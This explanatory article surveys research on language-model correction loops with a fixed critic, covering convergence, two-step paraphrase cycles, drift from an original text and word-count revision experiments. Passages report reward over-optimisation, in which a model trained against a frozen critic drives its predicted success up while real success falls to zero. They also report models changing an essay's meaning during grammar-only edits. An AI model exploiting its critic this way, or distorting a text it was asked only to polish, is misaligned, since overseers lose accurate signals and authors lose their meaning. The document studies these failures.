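# Iterated self-correction by a fixed critic: convergence, oscillation and drift

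## How a correction loop with a fixed critic works

In a correction loop, a language model produces an output, a critic assesses it, and the assessment guides the next attempt. The critic is fixed if it stays unchanged in every round, even when it is assessing the results of its own earlier corrections. People use these loops to polish prose, repair code and train models with fewer human labels. Some loops settle on a final version, some alternate between versions, and some drift steadily away from the intended result.

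For example, a model drafts the email "Send me the data ASAP". A criticism prompt to the same model produces the comment that the request sounds rude, and a revision prompt produces "Hi Ashley, could you please send me the data at your earliest convenience?" The new draft then gets exactly the same criticism prompt, and the process repeats until the model produces no further criticism or someone stops the loop.

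*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses two versions of an email to illustrate how people redraft, then applies the same process to a language model. One model, whose weights don't change, produces a first output, gives feedback on it and rewrites it, with a fixed prompt for each step. The loop stops when the feedback contains a stop signal or after a set number of rounds, at most four in the paper's experiments. Across seven tasks, the final outputs beat single-pass outputs by about 20 percentage points on average, and most of the gain came in the early rounds. On a task that required fitting a long list of given concepts into one sentence, the score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7. The paper introduced the idea in this general form, although Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, had already made a model criticise and revise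 its answers under written principles.

### The parts of the loop

A critic assesses an output and so influences the next one. It can be a judge, a reward model or a verifier. A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. A reward model is a network trained on people's preferences to give each output a number. A verifier is a program that checks an output against exact rules, for example by running code against its tests. The reviser is the model that rewrites the output after the assessment, and a round is one pass of assessment and correction.

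The critic and reviser can be the same network under two prompts, as in Self-Refine. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this same-model correction and distinguishes it from cross-model correction, where a different model gives the feedback or does the rewriting. It also describes direct refinement, in which the model is prompted once for a better version and writes no separate criticism, so the critic is only implicit in what the model changes and what it leaves alone. The paper surveys work up to May 2024 and finds that feedback was the weak point of most loops.

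A critic is fixed, or frozen, if its weights, prompt and rules stay the same between rounds. Its remarks may still differ each round because the drafts change.

### Loops that rewrite and loops that retrain

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, distinguish inference refinement, which improves outputs without changing the model's parameters, from model optimisation, which changes the parameters. Correction loops can be divided the same way. In a rewriting loop, all weights stay fixed and only the text changes from round to round. In a retraining loop, the model produces outputs, the critic scores, selects or corrects them, and training then updates the model's weights. A bad round of retraining therefore affects every later answer, not just one document as in rewriting.

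Retraining loops can use a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt so that it gives the preferred answer a higher score. The gap between two scores is usually converted into a predicted preference with the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer either answer, and a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The model being trained learns only from these scores and is never given a correct answer to copy.

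KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the new model's outputs, and is zero only when the two models agree. If a base model (the model before any correction) answers yes and no equally often, and its retrained successor answers yes 80% of the time, the divergence is about 0.19. Training usually maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where β is a constant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say this penalty keeps the model near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers. An anchor is anything that pulls each round back towards a reference in this way.

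Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which that paper introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers labelled with a preference, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with both measured against the reference model. The original DPO uses one fixed set of pairs, so it has no loop. It becomes a loop when a judge labels new pairs from each updated model, and the critic is fixed if the judge stays the same.

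The choice of reference model matters as much as the strength of the penalty, β. Rafailov and colleagues use a formula in which the best solution to the penalised objective is each answer's reference probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose this factor favours answer A over answer B by two to one, and the base model gives both equally often. If the base model remains the reference, the optimum is 67% A in every round. If each round instead takes the previous round's model as its reference, with the same critic and β, the factor applies again each time. A's share is then 67% after one round, 80% after two, 89% after three and 99.9% after ten, and it approaches 100% as the rounds continue.

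### Settling, cycling and drifting

A fixed point is an output or a model that another round leaves unchanged. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write a rewriting loop as V(t+1) = R(V(t)), where V(t) is the text after t rounds and R is the model with its prompt and decoding settings held constant. At a fixed point, R returns the text it received. Because a model may keep moving commas in a text that is otherwise finished, they also define an approximate fixed point, which requires two successive rounds that each have a normalised edit distance below 0.02 and change the word count by less than 3%.

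In this notation, the next version is assumed to depend only on the current one. Self-Refine does not meet this assumption because its revision prompt contains all earlier drafts and comments, so the same draft could come up twice and lead to different successors. Random sampling can also produce different successors from the same draft.

Reaching a fixed point is not evidence that the answer is good. On mathematics problems, Self-Refine improved scores by at most 0.2 points, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. A loop with that critic stops almost at once, whether the answer is right or wrong.

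A cycle is a sequence of states that repeats, such as two drafts that keep replacing each other. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes correction loops in terms of control engineering, with the language model as the machine being controlled, the critic as the sensor and an error-free answer as the target setting. Overshoot is a correction that damages something that was right. Oscillation occurs when an answer differs from the previous one but matches the one before that. On 440 reasoning tasks with GPT-4, a bare request to reconsider produced at least one such reversal in 14.5% of tasks, and Self-Refine did so in 11.2%. CyberCorrect's own loop allowed only three corrections, too few to tell a single reversal from a lasting cycle. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence. Over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, each new paraphrase resembled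 the one two steps before it. That experiment involved no request for criticism, so a model can fall into a cycle without an explicit critic.

Drift is growing distance from a reference, so the term needs a stated reference to be meaningful. The reference can be the original text, with distance measured by counting edits, or the base model, with distance measured by KL divergence. It can also be true quality, meaning what the critic's score is supposed to stand for (human ratings, correct answers or the verdict of a stronger reference judge). Any useful revision moves away from the original text, and any training that works moves away from the base model, so only growing distance from true quality is bad in itself.

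### A toy loop with a word target

In a hypothetical correction loop, a draft has x words and the critic's target is c = 100 words. Each round changes the draft's length from x to x + g(c − x), where g is how strongly the reviser reacts to the criticism. With g = 1, the reviser corrects the whole error in one round. The reviser undercorrects if g is smaller and overcorrects if it is larger.

| g | Start | Length after rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Outcome |
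|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 | closes in steadily on 100 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 180, 36, 151.2, 59.04 | swings inwards to 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 200, 0, 200, 0 | alternates for ever |
| 2.2 | 90 | 112, 85.6, 117.28, 79.264 | swings outwards |

Each round multiplies the distance from the target by 1 − g, which explains the results in the table. With g = 0.5, the error halves each round. With g = 1.8, the factor is −0.8, so the error changes sign and shrinks by a fifth each round. At g = 2, the factor is −1, and the length alternates between its starting value x and 200 − x, unless the draft starts at exactly 100 words. Above 2, the swings grow, at least until they reach a limit the formula leaves out, such as the minimum length of zero words. The critic sets the target c, while the reviser sets g. Freezing the critic therefore fixes c but not g, so a loop with a perfectly constant critic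 can still fail to converge.

Now suppose that readers want 80 words. The loop with g = 0.5 still converges to 100, which is 20 words too many. The critic's score improves every round, but the draft's distance from the length readers want goes from 80 words to 30, 5, 7.5 and 13.75, and eventually approaches 20. The best draft is the one after round two, but the critic's score doesn't show which draft that is. The stage in which the score still rises while true quality falls is called over-optimisation, and it can also occur on a larger scale when a model is retrained against a reward model.

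So the three outcomes can overlap. A loop can settle by the critic's measure while drifting from true quality. A loop with g = 2 cycles between 0 and 200 words, and both lengths are further from the readers' preferred 80 than most first drafts would be. Knowing that a loop converged still leaves open what it converged to and how far that is from a given reference.

### Why a frozen critic need not stay accurate

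The toy critic counts words equally well at 0 and at 200, but a trained critic can be less accurate on outputs unlike those it learned from. Each round of correction changes the mix of outputs that the critic scores. Corrections favor outputs with undeserved high scores as strongly as those with deserved ones, so the loop tends to produce outputs that the critic overrates.

Han, Hu and Liu (2026) report an extreme case in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*. They trained a small language model of 105 million parameters on number and logic puzzles. A verifier decides whether a finished answer is right. A learned critic (in reinforcement learning the word usually has this narrower sense) predicts the verdict from a half-finished answer, and training pushes the model towards higher predictions. In the normal procedure the critic keeps learning from fresh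 verdicts, and accuracy on one of the puzzles, Game24, rose from 44.0% to 58.2%. When the critic was frozen, its predicted log-odds of success rose from about 3, which is equivalent to 95% confidence, to over 80, while actual success on the same batch fell from 78% to 0%. The design makes this sort of failure unusually easy because each update uses the critic's gradient, the direction in which its prediction rises fastest. A critic that returns only a score or a comment provides much less information about how to raise its rating.

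A fixed critic can also go stale without anything exploiting it. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ECHO, a system in which a critic diagnoses an agent's attempt, the agent tries again with the diagnosis in its prompt, and a separate reward scores the result. The causes of failure shifted during training, which the paper describes as a move from coarse mistakes towards subtle ones. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the agent scored 83.60 on a simulated shopping site with a frozen critic and 90.03 with a critic that trained alongside it. On simulated science tasks, the scores were 68.58 and 82.88. Ordinary reinforcement learning without critique reached 79.14 on those tasks, so using the frozen critic was worse than using none. Part of the gap between the two critics may come from the frozen critic's lack of additional training rather than from staleness. But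 on the shopping site, the frozen version looked strong early on and slowed later, which fits the staleness explanation.

A fixed critic can keep distinguishing right answers from wrong ones as the model trains against it. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze a critic that had learned to predict whether mathematics answers were correct, then used it as the only reward for further training. They tracked its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The AUC stayed flat in healthy runs. Its one significant fall, from 0.968 to 0.932, came when most of the model's responses were unfinished.

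The raw score was unsafe to train on even though its AUC stayed steady. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic scored longer ones lower, and a model trained on the raw score stopped reasoning. This bias was present before the inputs had changed. The remedy was to correct the score for length, then give a reward of 1 if it cleared a threshold and 0 otherwise, so that raising the score further brought no extra reward. With this change, training on the frozen critic's scores matched training on the verifier's own labels over 300 updates.

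## Repeated polishing of a text by the same model

In the simplest rewriting loop, a model receives a text with an instruction to improve it, returns a new version, and then receives that version with the same instruction. This is repeated direct refinement. There is no separate critic, so the model and the instruction, which stay the same in every round, together act as the fixed critic. Anyone who pastes a paragraph back into a chatbot for another pass is running this loop by hand.

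### Abstracts that stop changing

Wu and colleagues ran the loop for ten rounds on 50 abstracts from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In each round, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the paper's title and current abstract, and told it to act as an expert scientific editor. They instructed it to improve clarity, coherence, conciseness and style while keeping every claim, method, result and number the same. They also told it to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal, and to avoid swapping synonyms. They ran each abstract through the loop at the default temperature and again at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random each word choice is, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable word.

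Edit size was measured as the normalised edit distance between successive versions. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. A distance of 0 means the text has reached an exact fixed point. All the abstracts reached at least an approximate fixed point. A smaller set of 15 abstracts from ICML 2020 was used to check that the result didn't depend on recent writing habits.

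| Abstracts | Temperature | Reached an exact fixed point | Mean rounds to exact fixed point | Mean rounds to approximate fixed point | Mean edit in round 10 | Unchanged in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | default | 94% | 4.66 | 2.42 | 0.0055 | 56% |
| 2025 | 0 | 100% | 2.60 | 1.38 | 0.0003 | 92% |
| 2020 | 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 1.67 | 0.0010 | 80% |

Some texts that seemed fixed later changed again. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 abstracts had a round in which nothing changed, but 22 of the 50 changed in round ten. At least 19 abstracts must therefore have stopped changing and then changed again, which is possible when the model samples its words at random. This shouldn't happen at temperature 0, because a deterministic reviser that returns a text unchanged once will do so every time. Yet four of the 50 changed in the last round, after all 50 had gone through at least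 one round unchanged, so some randomness evidently remained.

At the default temperature, the average edit size closely follows the curve A·exp(−kt) + c, with A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070 (R² = 0.990). Rounds are numbered from t = 0, so the fitted size of the first edit is A + c. The edits shrink toward c rather than zero, and the part above c falls by about 60% each round, since exp(−0.923) is about 0.397. The table below gives the fitted values and converts them for a 1,500-character abstract, assuming the distance is computed over characters.

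| Round | Fitted edit size | Edits in a 1,500-character abstract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0655 | 98 |
| 2 | 0.0302 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.0162 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.0107 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.0085 | 13 |
| Much later | 0.0070 | 10 or 11 |

Wu and colleagues call this process textual relaxation. Repeated revision quickly moves the text into a region the model prefers, after which only small surface changes continue. They suggest stopping once the size of the edits stays below a threshold of 0.02 for consecutive rounds, which would be after three or four rounds on the fitted curve.

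They also report no evidence of persistent oscillation, but their measure is poor at detecting it. A hyphen added in one round and removed in the next would produce the same small, constant edit size as random changes. Some of the floor in edit size could therefore come from tiny cycles.

The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten temperature-0 abstracts to check whether the settled texts were also better. On a scale of 1 to 5, average clarity rose from 4.0 for the originals to 4.7 for the first revisions and 5.0 for the tenth. Conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 to 5.0, and scientific style from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0. Technical fidelity stayed at 5.0, and Gemini picked the tenth revision as the best for every abstract.

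This is weak evidence of improvement because it comes from ten abstracts and one judge, with no human readers. It is also a little odd that conciseness and style scores rose more after the first revision than during it, although the first round made the largest edit on average. The small later edits may have been unusually valuable, or a judge that compares three versions may exaggerate the differences between them. Using Gemini as the judge at least avoids having GPT-5.5 grade its own prose, since judges can favour their own text.

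### Whether different drafts end in the same place

Shrinking edits show that one sequence of drafts is slowing down, but not that two different drafts of the same abstract would end up as the same text. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) point out this limit of the fitted curve above in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*. Their model of refinement has a preferred text x*. In each round, the expected distance from x* is at most ρ times the previous distance, plus an allowance σ for random variation. If ρ is below 1, the upper bound on edit size shrinks exponentially towards a floor, as the fitted curve does. Under this model, the fit would give ρ ≈ 0.397 and σ ≈ 0.0021.

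Shrinking edits don't show that different drafts will converge on the same text. Suppose a reviser halves the distance between a draft's length and the nearest multiple of 100 words in each round. A draft of 80 words grows to 90, 95 and 97.5 words, and a draft of 180 grows to 190, 195 and 197.5. The edits are 10, 5 and 2.5 words in both cases, so each draft seems to be settling towards a fixed length, but the two drafts remain 100 words apart in every round.

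Wu, Yu and Yin propose refining several initial drafts and measuring whether the distances between them shrink at the rate estimated from a single sequence. The experiment on abstracts had only one starting text per paper, so it can't test this. The result matters to writers because if every draft led to the same endpoint, the model's preferences would eventually erase the differences between first drafts. If there were many endpoints, the author's choices would still affect the final text.

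### Paraphrases that alternate

A loop that must change the text in every round can't settle on a fixed point. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* ran such a loop for 15 rounds on 1,000 English and 400 Chinese sentences. The English tests used eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3 and three sizes of Qwen2.5. In each round the model produced ten candidate paraphrases, and the most probable one became the next input.

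The researchers found the cycles by comparing every version of a text with every other version, not only with the one before it. Even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered versions, but the two groups differed. In one sentence about the filibuster, GPT-4o-mini changed "safeguard to prevent" to "protection to stop" and then back, though the restored version also contained the word "simple", which the original lacked.

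The strength of the two-step cycle was scored as 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, so an exact cycle scores 1. In the English results, Llama 3 70B had a relatively weak cycle, at 0.60. Mistral 7B scored 0.71, Llama 3 8B 0.72, GPT-4o 0.81, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86.

The score can't establish a cycle by itself, because a text that never changes also scores 1. Based on the fitted curve, the abstracts that GPT-5.5 polished would score about 0.98 and so appear more periodic than these paraphrases. The evidence for a cycle comes from comparing all versions. In a two-step cycle, neighbouring versions differ more than versions two rounds apart, whereas in a settled text both differences are close to zero.

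The paper's explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B, so a model that has to change B can easily go back to A. Over successive rounds, the model assigned increasingly high probability to each new version given the previous one, and to the previous version given the new one.

The cycles survived most attempts to break them:

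- **Prompt.** Picking one of four paraphrasing prompts at random in each round left the two-step pattern in place. A more complex prompt that demanded varied grammar lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67.
- **Model.** Alternating among GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also left the cycle intact, so it doesn't depend on one particular frozen model.
- **Temperature.** A higher temperature made the versions differ more, but they kept alternating. Raising it further produced nonsense.
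- **Outside edits.** Altering 5% of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms, and to 0.62 with swapped words.
- **Memory.** When the model also saw the previous version and had to differ from it as well, the cycle grew from two steps to three.

Part of the cycle's strength came from always keeping the most probable candidate. Choosing a candidate at random instead weakened the cycle, and the text lost little of its meaning.

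The same study also tested polishing, and its result conflicts with the experiment on abstracts. Repeatedly polished paragraphs alternated too, with a score of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for paraphrased ones. The results may differ because GPT-5.5's prompt explicitly allowed it to leave good sentences alone, so it could return the text unchanged. But the two experiments also used different models and texts, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

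### Small edits that add up

A series of small edits can take a text far from the original. For example, a model might change "the minister must resign" to "the minister should resign" in the first round, "the minister should consider resigning" in the second, and "the minister may wish to reflect on her position" in the third, which no longer demands that she resign.

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of drift in an editor built to avoid it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to suggest edits that make arguments from online discussions more appropriate, for instance by removing personal attacks. Training rewarded edits that kept the sentence's meaning, stayed fluent and followed the patterns of human edits, with a separate reward based on how appropriate the whole argument became.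 They then froze the editor and ran it on its own output for 11 rounds, by which point the share of arguments that a classifier rated appropriate had levelled off.

Between the first round and the last, the share of edits that preserved their sentence's meaning fell by only 0.068, but the similarity between the whole argument and the original fell by 0.243, from 0.742 to about 0.50 (identical texts score 1). The share of edits that passed the fluency check fell from 0.757 to about 0.45, while the share of arguments rated appropriate rose from 42% to about 66%. The meaning check compared each edited sentence with its version just before the edit, so a long series of acceptable edits could move the argument far from the original. Comparing each new version with the original argument would have provided a fixed reference point.

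Human ratings of the text's quality rose even though it drifted from the original and lost fluency by the automatic measures. When native English speakers compared versions of 100 arguments for overall quality, they ranked the version after 11 rounds first in 82% of cases and the version after one round first in 9%. These ratings of overall quality don't show whether the author's point survived.

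The first round lowered the similarity to the original from 1 to 0.742, and almost half of the total loss came in later rounds. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied such single revisions in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They gave three commercial models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback on each essay. The models' revisions changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions did, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits or only grammar corrections.

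A student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. In a grammar-only edit, Claude Haiku reversed the claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. An instruction to preserve meaning therefore does not guarantee that the model will preserve it, and Gemini's perfect fidelity scores for the ten abstracts would be more convincing if human experts checked them.

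The models also moved the essays in a common direction and made them less diverse. This hints that different starting texts might converge, but one round on essays about a single topic isn't enough to tell where they would end up.

### Programs that grow and stop working

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tested vague requests such as "improve it", "make it better" and "refine it" over 12 turns. They tested four models on 50 tasks in each of three areas, which were programming, mathematics and scientific idea generation. After the first turn, the model saw only its previous output and the request to improve it, not the original task.

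On programming tasks, the strongest models passed most often in the first turn, and their pass rates often fell to nearly 0% by the fourth. With the request "make it better", Claude Sonnet 4's programs also grew, averaging 2.5 times their original length at turn two, 9.4 times at turn three, 26 times at turn four and 44 times at turn five. The length then stabilized at about 43 to 49 times the original, but the programs mostly failed their tests.

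Hiding the task made this failure more likely, because the model could no longer check its changes against what the program was supposed to do. In an ordinary conversation, the task usually stays visible. The decline also wasn't universal. In one run, Llama 3.1 8B's code passed in 10 of 12 turns, failing only in turns 5 and 6 because of an undefined name and an unfinished string. But a Gemini judge's rating of how well the code suited the simple task fell from 7 to 1 out of 10.

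In the idea tasks, how much the text kept changing depended on the instruction. Javaji and colleagues measured the change in meaning between successive turns, with 0 meaning no change. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to "refine" an idea, this change fell from 0.182 at turn two to 0.068 at turn 12. When it was asked to make the idea "more novel and surprising", the change stayed high, at 0.242 and 0.207 for the same turns. In one run with the second instruction, a proposal for tiny sensors that follow ocean currents had become one for quantum-entangled organisms by turn three, and by turn 12 it described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. The judge's originality score rose from 6 to 9 and stayed there, while feasibility fell from 5 to 1.

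An instruction to be more novel can apply to any text, however strange it already is, but GPT-5.5's editing prompt included a condition for when to stop making changes. Repeated edits by the same model under a fixed instruction can therefore settle or keep drifting, depending on the instruction.

### Improvement or stagnation

When a text stops changing under repeated revision, Wu and colleagues consider the revision successfully finished, while DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, considers it stagnant. In DeVilling's view, a model that only rereads its own text has no new evidence to correct a mistake, so it rewords the mistake until the wording settles.

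The Mirror Loop experiment covered 144 ten-round sequences in which GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash worked on arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection tasks. The models revised alone throughout half of the sequences, and in the rest they also received one outside check in round three, such as a calculation or a factual lookup. Without a check, the average edit distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in rounds one and two to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, while accuracy on arithmetic and programming stayed flat or declined slightly. With a check, the average edit was 28% larger in round four than in round two.

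The strongest evidence for stagnation is the accuracy result, which supports the claim that smoother wording can leave errors in place. The evidence that these texts had stopped changing is weaker. Their late edits were still about 12 times the floor for the polished abstracts. DeVilling counted a sequence as having reached a plateau once its average edit over three rounds stayed below 0.05. Only nine of the 24 unchecked GPT-4o-mini sequences met that standard, and four met a stricter threshold of 0.02.

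The instruction also told the models to improve or correct their answers without adding new information, except during the outside check, so the lack of new information is partly a result of following instructions. The text changed more after the check, but this rebound doesn't show that it became more accurate. An irrelevant paragraph inserted in round three might also have produced larger edits. A better test would compare useful checks with useless ones and report accuracy for both. This is easier in loops with exact length or wording rules, because a program can check every draft.

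DeVilling's post *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding* responds to the objection that the models may simply have been converging on a standard phrasing. It argues that accuracy should then have risen, which it didn't. But flat accuracy doesn't rule out the objection, because a wrong answer can have a standard phrasing too. The post accepts that models can correct themselves when they have access to outside checks.

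The two readings mostly concern different qualities. A model can make a sentence clearer using only the sentence and what it learned in training, but correcting a false number may require a fact it doesn't have. The experiment on abstracts measured prose quality, and its prompt required the model to preserve every claim, so a text could get a perfect fidelity score and still contain all its original errors. The Mirror Loop experiment measured accuracy and did not rate prose quality. Both readings could be right, in which case repeated polishing improves the prose but leaves the mistakes in place.

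The broader claim that a closed loop must end in a fixed point is harder to defend, because the paraphrasing loops received no outside information and still cycled. Accuracy can also rise without an outside check. In the mathematics tasks that Javaji and colleagues ran, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over 12 turns. It reached about 82% when the model was asked to elaborate on each step, compared with about 34% when it was told to "improve it". These gains are surprisingly large for a small model on problems chosen for their difficulty, and a Gemini model did the grading, so they need independent confirmation. If they hold up, extra reasoning can sometimes serve the purpose that DeVilling assigns to outside evidence.

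A correct answer isn't necessarily stable either. In one of those runs, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the smallest size from which a certain kind of graph is always connected, and was then repeatedly asked to improve its solution. It found the correct answer, 14, in turn three and kept it through turn six. In turn seven it switched to 15, which it gave in every later turn.

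## Revising a draft to exact length and wording rules

A rule such as "exactly 100 words" defines what counts as finished, and a program can check it without error. If the program correctly reports every broken rule after every draft and the loop still fails, the problem lies in how the model revises. An instruction such as "improve this" doesn't define a finished text, so if the drafts drift, it's hard to tell whether the critic or the reviser caused it.

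Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ran this test on 19 language models, with 480 tasks in each of three families of rules. The exact-length tasks set a word count between 10 and 500 and list three to five words or phrases the text must keep. The lexical tasks require certain words somewhere in the text, at given positions, or at the ends of sentences. The compositional tasks fix the number of sentences and either forbid some words or limit the length of each sentence. Every lexical and compositional task has a human-written text that follows all its rules, so impossible requests can't explain the failures on those tasks.

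Each model wrote its own first draft. After a failed draft, the program listed every violation, for instance that the text had 112 words, needed 12 words cut and lacked one required phrase. The model then wrote a new version, with its earlier drafts and the reports on them still in the conversation. The loop stopped at the first draft that met every rule, or after eight revisions.

The share of tasks solved, averaged over the three families, ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. The table gives the results for nine of the models.

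| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.5% | 58.8% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
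| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% | 34.2% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |
| Average of all 19 | 42.2% | 47.3% | 77.1% | 55.5% |

Model size alone doesn't explain the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, beat Qwen3 32B by almost 50 points on exact length. The conversation format also had a large effect. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.0% of the exact-length tasks in its own chat format and 47.7% in a plain-text format.

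The models differ in how they revise, even when the draft and the feedback are the same. To test whether some models did better only because they began with better drafts, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and three other models of similar size the same first drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama solved 76.2%, Gemma 2 9B 33.8%, Qwen3 14B 17.1% and GLM-4 9B 12.9%. The gaps were wider when Llama and each other model started from the other model's drafts. On GLM's drafts, for example, Llama solved 85.4% and GLM 8.3%.

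### How a model responds to a requested change

With word counts, we can measure a revision exactly. Let the error d be the draft's word count minus the target, so a 112-word draft with a 100-word target has d = 12. If the model changes the word count by a, the next error is d + a. The feedback always specifies a change of −d, which would bring the error to zero.

To see how far real edits depart from this, the researchers kept a set of drafts fixed and varied only the target, so that the feedback asked for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. For each request, they took the model's median change over 24 texts, then plotted it against the requested change to get the model's response curve. They did this for ten models and repeated the test on 48 other texts. Each model's curve kept much the same shape (the rank correlations were all above 0.85).

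The hypothetical revisers below show how different curves affect repeated revision. The target is 100 words, and each reviser rounds the number of words it adds or deletes down to a whole number.

| Reviser's habit | Word count, from the first draft on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Makes half the requested change | 120, 110, 105, 103, 102, 101, 101 | stuck one word over |
| Makes 1.5 times the requested change | 120, 90, 105, 98, 101, 100 | swings inwards and hits the target |
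| Makes twice the requested change | 120, 80, 120, 80 | swings for ever |
| Ignores requests to delete ten words or fewer | 108, 108, 108 | stuck eight words over |
| Deletes 1.5 times what is asked, adds half | 120, 90, 95, 97, 98, 99, 99 | stuck one word short |

As in the toy loop at the start, under-correction brings the draft closer to the target length, and over-correction makes the length swing above and below it. But real drafts have whole numbers of words, so the reviser in the first row stalls at 101, where it is asked to delete one word and deletes none. A dead zone, a range of requests that produce no change in length, can stop the loop much further from the target. A real model can also correct more strongly in one direction than the other, and a lasting swing requires over-correction in both. For example, a reviser that deletes three times as many words as asked and adds 1.5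 times as many goes from 110 words to 80 and back to 110. If it over-corrects only when deleting, as in the last row, it crosses the target once and then approaches it from below.

The real curves showed several of these patterns. Qwen3 32B deleted too many words for some deletion requests and added too few when asked to add. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero for every tested request from deleting 10 words to adding 20. If it always behaved like its median, any draft between 80 and 110 words would stay the same length when the target was 100. It solved 15.4% of the exact-length tasks.

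Training models to follow instructions changed their curves, though not always in the same way. The untuned Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction in only 30.7% of edits, largely because of a dead zone for deletions, while the tuned version did so in 90.1%. For Qwen3 8B, tuning cut the share of edits that made the error larger from 47.3% to 14.2%, partly because the tuned model more often left the length unchanged (49.8% of edits, up from 35.9%).

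An edit in the right direction can overshoot and make the error larger. If the feedback asks a model to cut two words and it cuts five, the error grows from two words to three. The tuned Llama's edits still made the error larger 21.1% of the time.

A good response curve doesn't guarantee success in the full loop. Gemma 2 9B's curve stayed fairly close to exact correction in both directions, yet the model solved only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks. The median edit can be right while most individual edits miss, and a draft passes only if it has the exact word count and every required phrase. The curves also predicted edits in the full runs only modestly well. Using each model's own curve instead of one shared curve reduced the average prediction error from 17.45 words to 15.54. The tuned Llama's own curve did worse than the shared one, and for six of the nine models, predicting no change did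 better than the model's own curve. One likely reason is that the curves come from single revisions, whereas in a full run the model also sees its earlier drafts.

### Drafts that come back

Failed runs usually repeated one of their earlier drafts exactly. This happened in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs.

Of all 12,170 failures, about 56% ended with the same draft three times in a row, which Jiang and colleagues count as a fixed point. Another 11% ended in a cycle, 17% repeated a draft less regularly, and 17% never repeated one. Fixed points were about five times as common as cycles. The pattern was different in the paraphrasing loops, where the model had to change the text every time. In this task, it could return a rejected draft unchanged, and it often did.

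The study counted cycles of two, three or four drafts together. To count as a cycle, a run had to end with two identical blocks of drafts, such as A, B, A, B. Runs had at most nine drafts, too few for a cycle of five or more to complete twice, so any such cycles would be among the irregular repeats or the runs without repeats.

Ever-wider swings in word count seem to have been rare, at least among the seven models that the researchers reached through commercial interfaces. Of those models' 650 failed exact-length runs, 90.2% ended at the smallest error they had reached, though they may have swung back and forth earlier.

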